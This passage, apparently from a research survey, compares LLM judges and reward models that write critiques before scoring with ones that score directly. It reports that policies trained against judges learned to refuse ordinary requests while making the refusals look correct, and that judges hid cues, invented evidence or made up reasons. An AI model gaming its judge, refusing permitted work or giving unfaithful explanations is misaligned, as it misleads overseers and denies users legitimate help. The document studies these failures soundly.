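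GenRM has a milder version of CLoud's confound. Both versions of GenRM were trained to write correct solutions, so the direct one wasn't limited to yes-or-no labels. But only the critique-first version was trained on text that explained what was wrong with particular solutions. Its teacher, Gemini, did worse than GenRM when judging without a correct solution, even with 32 critiques, so imitating Gemini can't fully explain GenRM's performance.

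### Weak critics and strong critics

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested whether bad critiques can make a reward model's scores worse. They had six language models write critiques, trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of answers with critiques attached, and tested each reward model with critiques from the same language model that had written its training critiques. The table shows RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, for two of the starting models and two of the critics.

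| Reward model built on | Critic | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command R 35B | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R 35B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 33.5 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

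The weak critic lowered the small reward model's accuracy in every category except chat, where the scores mean little because most are far below the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the small model's accuracy in reasoning by 20 points. Command R had already trained on a large amount of preference data, and all six critics lowered its accuracy in chat, safety and reasoning. Some of them helped it, but only in hard chat. A scorer that already judges well can lose accuracy when it has to read critiques, even good ones, at least with only 5,000 pairs to learn how to use them.

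Critiques also seem to reduce the number of labels a reward model needs more than they raise its maximum accuracy. With critiques from Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model, training on 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 90,000 without critiques, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were an exception, since 5,000 pairs with them beat 200,000 without. But that reward model receives a critique from a much stronger model every time it scores, so the result doesn't show that a judge becomes more accurate by writing its own critiques.

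Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge. When they asked Command R+ itself to rate answers from 0 to 10, it scored the better answer higher in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. The reward models that read its critiques did much better. But both of Command R+'s figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably more because of ties than because the model lacked knowledge. Ties are common on a scale with 11 values, and the test counts them as errors.

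In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Critic-RM, which writes its own training critiques, filters out the poor ones, and then learns to write critiques and predict scores together. They report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges. This is about as large as CLoud's gain, so a gain of this size doesn't seem to require critiques from a stronger model. However, the range covers both kinds of baseline, and only the standard reward models were trained to score directly.

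People can also supply the critiques. In *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), annotators ranked answers to questions about images and videos and explained their rankings. A 7-billion-parameter model picked the better answer in 75% of test pairs when it was trained only to score. Accuracy rose to 79% when the model was trained to write the annotators' brief explanations before scoring, and to 85% when GPT-4o expanded those explanations before training. It reached 93% when the trained judge read the annotators' own explanations during the test, but the annotators also decided which answers were right, so their explanations may reveal the correct choice.

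The scoring head in that study learned from the annotators' critiques instead of the model's own. Training on annotators' critiques had hurt CLoud, but this judge still beat the direct scorer, and it might have done better if trained on its own critiques. The test has only 170 pairs. Accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on questions that call for long answers, but fell from 79% to 71% on those that call for short ones. Sampling several critiques and averaging the scores lowered accuracy, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques.

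### Reasoning reward models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained reward models by reinforcement to reason at length, rewarding them for correct verdicts without showing them how to reach one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports one of the few comparisons with a version that doesn't reason. Both versions read two answers and choose the better one. They share their base models, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and about 420,000 training pairs. Neither learned from a teacher's critiques of the answers, so this comparison avoids CLoud's main confound. These are the percentages of correct choices on RewardBench:

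| Category | Direct, 7 billion | Reasoning, 7 billion | Direct, 32 billion | Reasoning, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

The overall gains are 2.0 and 0.8 points, much smaller than CLoud's, and they come entirely from the reasoning category, where the judge compares correct mathematics or code with incorrect versions. Averaged over the other three categories, the direct judge scores 0.8 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 points higher at 32 billion, whereas CLoud beat its direct scorer in every category. The different base models could explain some of that contrast, but it is also consistent with the teacher's critiques having given CLoud its lead outside reasoning. On a separate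 test of human preferences, the judge that reasons agreed with people 2 to 3 points more often at both sizes, so writing may still help a little with taste.

The gain in the reasoning category matches the result for StepWiser's larger judge, which benefited from writing almost entirely by finding more errors.

These judges gained more from extra computation than CLoud did. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, with some gain in every category. Letting the judges reason longer before answering also improved accuracy at every model size tested, as the theory of sequential computation predicts.

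Reasoning doesn't always stop a judge from guessing on difficult items, however. *J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained with reinforcement learning still choose at random on difficult pairs, and often switch to the other answer when the same pair appears in reverse order. A judge that scores one step at a time can't make this mistake, but it could be guessing just as much without anyone noticing, and its critique would still look reasoned.

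Better critiques also don't always lead to more accurate scores. *Think, then Score* (2026) describes DeScore, a video reward model that writes its reasoning and then computes a score in a separate module. Written reasoning improved its predictions. But when reinforcement learning trained only the reasoning, the critiques improved while the scores became less accurate, because nothing kept the scoring module adjusted to the new text. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss to this stage corrected the problem. Hiding random parts of the model's input during training also improved its scoring, because it made the scoring module use the video instead of relying too heavily on the written reasoning.

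Developers who want both good scores and good critiques therefore have to measure them separately. *EnGRICH* (2026), which describes a reward model trained with critiques from people, measures critiques by comparing them with human feedback. GPT-5.5 turns a person's feedback on two answers into a checklist of three to seven points, splits the model's critique into separate claims, and matches each claim to at most one point. If a critique makes ten claims and three of them match different points on a five-point checklist, it covers 60% of the checklist, but 30% of its claims match something the person wrote. Every model in that evaluation writes a critique before choosing an answer, so the evaluation compares the quality of critiques but doesn't test whether writing one makes the choice more accurate.

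## Prompted judges with the critique switched off

When two judges have had different training, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from writing. Prompted judges avoid much of this problem. An experimenter can take one finished model, give it the same items twice, and change only whether it writes before it scores. Researchers do this in three ways, which have different effects:

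- They change whether the prompt asks for a critique before the score.
- They turn a reasoning model's thinking mode on or off. Users often can't see this text.
- They change whether the explanation comes before or after the score.

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) treats the first two as separate set-ups, because a model can write an analysis on request without training in long reasoning, whereas a thinking mode comes from such training. It also restricts the model's output so that nearly every reply contains a valid label. Otherwise, a judge that runs out of space or gets the format wrong can appear to have poor judgement.

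### Explanations before and after the score

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can't change it. Comparing explanation-first with score-first prompts is a useful test because the requests are similar and the judge writes both parts each time, but the score can draw on the explanation only when the explanation comes first. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that putting the analysis first gave better results on 85% of its measures. When the rating came first, the explanation sometimes didn't match it.

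The order can also raise or lower scores overall. In one set-up in *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored dialogues 5.34 on average when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. This doesn't show which order is more accurate. But a MONA overseer's scores go straight into the agent's reward, so a two-point shift caused by the order would be a serious problem.

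### How a critique narrows the score distribution

Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. Developers usually take the most likely one and discard the rest. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with taking the mean:

mean score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9),

where p(k) is the probability of score k on their nine-point scale.

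The difference matters when two answers are close. Suppose a judge rates answers A and B from 1 to 5, first without a critique and then after writing one, with the following probabilities.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no critique | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.95 |
| B, no critique | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.40 |
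| A, after a critique | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B, after a critique | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 4 | 4.01 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, with or without a critique, so it can't separate them. Without a critique, the mean score still puts A clearly ahead, because the judge gives more probability to lower scores for B. After each critique concludes that the answer is good, the judge gives almost no probability to lower scores for either answer, and B's mean is very slightly higher.

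Wang and colleagues found this narrowing in real judges. They rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of each distribution on RewardBench. The average fell from 0.103 without a critique to 0.039 with one for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then measured the percentage of cases in which each judge scored the better answer higher, counting ties as half right.

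| Judge | Most likely score, with critique | Most likely score, no critique | Mean, with critique | Mean, no critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the critique raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when Wang and colleagues used the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score. An experimenter who reads only the printed score would therefore miss most of the gain. With the mean, the gain also varied widely between judges, from 6.6 to 10.6 points for the three small ones to 0.6 for GPT-4o.

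Ties explain nearly all of the mean score's advantage over the most likely score. Without a critique, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties this way should add 0.35 × 19, or about 6.7 points, and the observed gain was 7.1. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a scorer that grades 20 documents at once from 0 to 3. With only four possible printed grades, many documents would tie, but 99.6% of the mean scores were distinct.

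The narrowing follows from scoring after a single critique. If k is the score and z the critique, the total variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(k) = average over z of Var(k | z) + variance over z of the mean of k given z.

A judge's uncertainty has two parts, the doubt that remains after a critique and the disagreement between critiques. A judge that writes one critique and then reads out its probabilities captures only the first. Averaging over many critiques, as GenRM does with 32, would bring the disagreement back into the score. Wang and colleagues used a single critique, generated by always choosing the most probable next word, so they didn't test whether averaging would recover the lost accuracy. They also used only one prompt for each type of judgement, and it asked for a brief explanation.

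Brief explanations may be too short to check anything. On RewardBench's mathematics and code, where written checking ought to help, dropping the critique raised the three small judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points when scores were the mean of each judge's score distribution, but changed it by at most 4 points when they were the most likely score. The critiques seem to have made right and wrong solutions harder to tell apart without finding many errors.

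Small judges needed the critique when they had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. GPT-4o did slightly better without a critique on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. Its squared error in this task was always lowest without a critique, so writing a critique made its confidence less accurate even where it didn't change which answer it picked.

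### Thinking mode on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached the opposite conclusion by testing Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking switched on and off. They used the same prompts in both modes and showed each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench.

| Category | 0.6 billion, off | 0.6 billion, on | 1.7 billion, off | 1.7 billion, on | 4 billion, off | 4 billion, on |
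|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Thinking adds about 10 points on average at every model size, but the gains in some categories depend on size. Mathematics and code improve by 19 to 21 points throughout. Hard chat improves only once the model is large enough, and ordinary chat improves mainly in the smallest model, since the largest is already close to perfect. Thinking makes almost no difference to safety in the two smaller models. On safety, a written list of criteria worked much better for the two larger models, taking the 4-billion-parameter judge to 95.3%.

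Thinking also used computation efficiently. For the largest model, it took 1.8 times as much computation as answering directly. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took 8.2 times as much and gained only 4.5 points. Combining repeated direct verdicts took three times as much and gained less than one point, so neither random noise in the direct verdicts nor a larger computation budget explains the advantage of thinking.

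Jayarao and colleagues also tried to mislead the largest judge, for example by swapping the order of the answers or adding a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. Its verdicts stayed the same about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%.

The conflict with Wang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In both studies, small judges that choose between two answers do better when they write before giving a verdict. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely verdict was 10 points less accurate on RewardBench without a critique, about the same drop as the Qwen3 models had without thinking. The apparent conflict is over small judges that score one answer at a time, which is closer to what a step judge does, but Jayarao and colleagues didn't test that.

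*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models, without further training, score single answers from 0 to 9 with thinking on and off. It compared their scores with those of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model. Agreement was generally higher with thinking on, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which often skipped the thinking. Thinking learned in training can therefore improve single scores, even though brief explanations from ordinary models made them worse. However, gpt-oss-120b also reasons before scoring, so the comparison may favour judges that do the same.

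### Policies trained against the two kinds of judge

Supplying rewards tests a judge harder than a benchmark does, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against both kinds of judge. They also trained most of the judges, so the comparison again includes differences in the judges' training. Each study used a stronger model as a reference judge to label the training data and to measure whether the policy had really improved.

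Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Policies trained against direct judges soon earned almost the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from the reference judge until the end of training.

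Those policies also exploited the judges. They learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusal look correct, and the reference judge accepted it. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one such policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Adding warnings to the judge's prompt didn't stop the strategy from working.

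Agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples didn't predict which judges would hold up. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed examples | Reference judge's view of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion | 87.8 | Improves, then gets worse |
| Direct, 14 billion, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Improves, then gets worse |
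| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Improves, then gets worse |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps improving |

Writing before scoring was not enough to produce the last result. The judge also had to learn from the reference judge's reasoning, and it may have learned to miss the same errors as well as to apply the same standards. If so, a policy that exploits those missed errors to get high scores from the judge would also get them from the reference judge.

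Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the reverse ranking in creative writing. Their policies wrote two stories at a time, a judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely. Judges that thought first were more accurate on fixed examples at every size, but judges that chose without thinking first trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their lead at the policies' peaks averaged 126 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, equivalent to winning about two games in three. The lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight comparisons.

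The direct judges learned by imitating labels and the thinking judges by reinforcement learning, so the written critiques may not explain the difference between them. Among 4-billion-parameter judges used without further training, the order was reversed and the thinking judge did better. The policy trained against the direct judge peaked at 476 points, while the one trained against the thinking judge ended the run at 542.

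Raychev and colleagues also used a reference judge that answers directly, and they warn that it may share preferences with the direct judges it trained. Shared preferences would also fit Liu and colleagues' results, since the winning judges in both studies worked the same way as the reference. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from a direct judge's policy in only 42. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line, which suggests that the policy had found a formula the judge rated highly.

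So neither kind of judge is safe to optimize against for long. This applies to MONA too, because even a single step can contain text that misleads the judge.

### Which tasks gain from writing

Reasoning helps judges most clearly when they have something to check. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that it helps them verify mathematics and code, makes little difference when they judge factual recall and short answers, and sometimes worsens their judgments by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

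Reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate, however, even when there is something to check. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones as judges of summaries and translations. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek V3, was much better than V3 at judging whether a summary agreed with its source. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.57, against 0.33 for V3. It was worse at judging coherence, relevance and fluency, which are harder to check line by line. But only two of the five reasoning models tested beat their ordinary counterparts at judging agreement with the source, and the paired models differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

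They also varied the amount of reasoning in one model, OpenAI's o3-mini. More reasoning raised its correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translations from 0.47 to 0.58 but made no difference to its ratings of summaries. The translation prompt already required every model to list the errors before scoring, so the hidden reasoning helped even when the model also wrote a critique.

Competition mathematics gives a judge plenty to check, but *Rethinking LLM Judges* found that letting judges reason freely about students' solutions did not significantly change their agreement with human graders and often made their grades less consistent. Reasoning within a set structure often improved agreement, especially for models trained to reason. Comparing the solution with a reference answer was the most reliable method, ranking in the top three for all five judges. A step judge has no reference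 answer for a task that is still under way. The closest substitute may be a record of finished runs, which Precog-RM uses without writing anything.

The best method may also vary from problem to problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies. A small model that chose a strategy after seeing only the problem and the reference answer cut squared error by up to 28% compared with the best fixed strategy. The best strategy for a problem also differed from the best overall strategy 76% of the time, but this is weak evidence on its own, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 were equally good and differed only by chance.

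A judge's size matters less than whether it has learned to reason well. Small ordinary models lost the most accuracy when they wrote brief explanations, while small Qwen3 models gained about 10 points by thinking. In stronger recent models, extra reasoning may add little. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found accuracy of 96.5% at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. The easy items left little room for improvement, but accuracy was also almost equal on ambiguous items, at 64.2% and 64.5%.

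Models differ widely in how much they reason when thinking is turned on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average ranged from 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Turning thinking on barely changed how much the five models agreed with one another. A finding that thinking made no difference is hard to interpret unless we know how long the reasoning was.

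How an experimenter reads a judge's score can decide the result before any of these factors matters. A direct judge, which Shan and colleagues' study lacks, would score steps from 0 to 10. If the experimenter took only its most likely score, two steps worth 0.66 and 0.74 could both get a 7, and the critique-first judge might win because of the rounding. Taking the mean score instead would give the direct judge a fair chance. The critique-first judge's mean score should then be used too, averaged over several critiques.

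## Whether the score depends on what the critique says

Comparing a judge's scores with and without a written critique can show that writing one makes the scores more accurate, but not that the scores depend on what the critique says. The judge may do better only because the extra tokens give it more room to compute, as some models did when given rows of dots, in which case the critique's content wouldn't matter. A critique can also be clear and correct while something else determines the score. Experimenters distinguish these cases by editing the critique to see whether the score changes, or by adding an irrelevant cue to the input to see whether the critique mentions it.

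### Editing the critique

Suppose a judge scores step B of the refund example at 0.80 after writing that the script will crash, that the error message will show the misspelled column, and that this agent usually fixes such mistakes. An experimenter can keep the task and the step the same, change the critique, and have the judge score the step again. The table shows the new scores for three invented judges.

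| Judge | Critique reworded | "Usually" changed to "rarely" | Critique replaced with dots | Critique deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses what the critique says | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Uses only the extra positions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Doesn't use the critique | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All three judges were equally accurate before the edits, but a supervisor can learn what the score depends on only from the first judge's critique. Experimenters can also replace the critique with one written about another step, or cut it off partway and have the judge give its score immediately. If the score is the same after one sentence as after ten, the last nine probably had little effect on it.

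Experiments that edit a critique to see whether the score changes are easy to misread. Many critiques end with a verdict, and if the judge merely copies it, the score will change only when the verdict does. The experimenter therefore has to remove the verdict and edit the reasons. The judge can also still see the step, and a good judge should ignore an edit that contradicts what the step plainly shows, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the critique was unfaithful.

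*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) checks how well tests that edit a model's reasoning agree with its own labels of which pieces of reasoning are unfaithful. The four models it used were answering questions rather than judging. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.06 and 0.32 for adding mistakes to the reasoning, between 0.04 and 0.30 for paraphrasing it, and between −0.15 and 0.39 for stopping it early. Such tests are therefore better for comparing judges over many items than for deciding whether one critique is faithful.

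CLoud's results are a partial swap test, since its accuracy fell when the scoring head was trained on a teacher's critiques and then given CLoud's own. Most studies of faithfulness in judges change the input rather than the critique.

### Cues that the explanation leaves out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of answers with invented labels, such as one dating an answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first answer. It also gives how often the judge's stated reason mentioned the label.

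| Judge | Label | Material | Change in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

A cue may have affected a choice even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The last row shows the opposite problem, where Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity even though swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices. These models are older and chose before giving a reason, so a judge that writes its critique first might behave differently.

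Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, controlled the material more tightly. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither should have been better. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries under five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: one label attributes a summary to a language model, and the other attributes the second summary to an older extraction program.
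- Flip: the same labels are the other way round.
- Placebo: the labels are badges that sound credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees them corrected.

They also padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more assertive, without changing its content. The judges worked under three prompts. The first asked for a verdict with a brief explanation, and the second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third required the judge to write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score from those notes alone, without changing them. The ranges below cover the five judges.

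| Measure | Brief explanation | Criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties declared without labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the assertive summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Under the first two prompts, correcting the labels changed about four in five verdicts, even though the summaries stayed the same. Locked notes prevented most of these changes. Frequent ties may explain part of this reduction, since a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has little to revise. But judges given the criteria also declared many ties when they saw no labels, and still changed their verdicts about as often as judges with the first prompt.

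Asking for criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding and assertive wording, which suggests that a more structured explanation is not necessarily sounder. But the output format in the prompt for this condition lists the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may have reasoned little in writing before they decided.

Tapwal and colleagues also report what share of the movement in verdicts went towards the label. With brief explanations, it was 100% in the Truth condition and about 0% in the Flip condition. If the judges had been following the labels, they should have moved towards them in both conditions. The share doesn't show how large the movement was, because when judges never declare ties, any overall shift must go entirely towards the label or entirely away from it.

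The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical. Their formula is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. Either way, an explanation's wording can change while its reasons stay the same. They tested only summaries and give no confidence intervals.

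A cue can also change the score by changing the critique. Suppose a badge marking the refund script as checked by an expert leads the judge to write a more favorable critique, which then raises the score. This judge would pass the editing tests, but its critique would never mention the badge. An experimenter could detect this by removing the badge and giving the judge the critique it wrote when the badge was there. If the score is 0.50 without the badge, 0.70 with it, and 0.68 in this mixed run, nearly all of the badge's influence passes through the critique. Locking the notes doesn't rule this out, because Tapwal and colleagues' judges could see the labels while writing the notes.

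### Judges that investigate first

Judges of agents often use tools to gather evidence before they decide, which should make them harder to mislead. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines cases in which a misleading cue changed the verdict of one of four such judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, from right to wrong. In one kind of failure, the judge investigated much as it had without the cue, reached the same conclusion, and then reversed its verdict to match the cue. In the other, it invented evidence or a requirement to justify the new verdict.

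The judges invented evidence most often when asked whether the agent had completed its task, probably because they could check the answer in the environment and needed false evidence to support a false verdict. On more subjective questions, they mostly reversed themselves, which a supervisor could catch because the verdict contradicts the findings above it. Invented evidence agrees with the verdict, so the supervisor would have to check it against the agent's work.

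Cues sometimes turned a wrong verdict into a right one, and about a third of these corrections happened because the judge ran a useful check it had skipped before.

### Reasoning that an experimenter planted

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited the reasoning itself, though in a task that involves no judging. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the model almost always included, such as Einstein. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, let the model continue, and then asked it why the item was missing. Some of the inserted sentences gave a plausible reason and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

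| Model | Item still listed, plausible reason | Item still listed, extreme reason | Planted reason disclosed, plausible | Planted reason disclosed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

All three models listed the item more than 99% of the time without the planted sentence, so the content of the reasoning clearly affected the answer. But when asked, the models rarely disclosed an extreme reason and usually made up a more respectable one, such as including a wider range of fields.

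The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 runs with a planted sentence, including those in which the model had kept the item and had no omission to explain. With a plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate of 35% across all runs could be as high as 63% among the runs that left the item out. The rates for extreme reasons would still be low.

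If a step judge's reasoning is hidden and a supervisor sees only the score and an explanation written afterward, the text that moved the score may be missing. This is a reason to keep and read the critique written before the score, instead of asking the judge for an explanation later.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Researchers who train judges have mostly asked instead whether the critique gives the reasons that people would give. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026) took 1,000 pairs of answers for which annotators had explained their preferences. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate claims, drop vague ones and merge duplicates, and kept pairs with three to seven claims. A judge then listed five reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched each human claim to at most one reason, with partial credit for partial matches.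 Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human claims that the judge's reasons cover.

In one example, a user wanted adverts for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini preferred the right answer. o3 covered three of the annotators' four claims, including that the losing adverts were too long and never named the app. o3-mini covered none. It praised the winner for using emoji and for putting "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but didn't check the length of either answer.

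The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 40%. The two OpenAI models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than the other's. A low figure doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are wrong. The judge may have given a valid reason that the annotators left out, and a judge that gives five reasons can't cover seven claims.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique, meaning one whose main arguments overlap too little with those of human critics. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. The difference makes sense, because a judge choosing between two answers can guess right half the time.

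Training judges on human-approved reasons reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *R-Align* (2026) describes judges trained this way and tested on three sets of preferences. When the 8-billion-parameter judge gave the right verdict, its reasons still didn't match the reference 22% to 35% of the time. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the range was 15% to 29%.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

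If better reasons lead to better verdicts, rewarding the reasons in training should raise accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored each critique between 0 and 1, with higher scores for covering more of the human claims and listing them earlier. The reward was this score if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. For comparison, they trained the same base models the same way but rewarded only the verdict. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

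| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, verdict and reasons | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The two versions gave correct verdicts about equally often during training, so the benefit appeared mainly on new material. Rewarding only the verdict also made the critiques worse. Rationale consistency was 25% before training. It fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward but rose to 37% when the reward included the reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero with both rewards.

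Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. This is strong evidence that a good critique doesn't guarantee a score that follows from it. The judge wrote its reasons first, so they were part of its input when it produced the verdict, but the reward didn't require it to use them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues give their judge a bonus during training when its verdict is right and its critique's main arguments are close enough to a person's. For data without human critiques, a second model predicts the bonus. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge without the bonus lowered its average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper reports 64.8% for the full judge, but the judge's seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%.

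*EnGRICH* reports less favourable results for both methods when retrained on two other base models. The figures are average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
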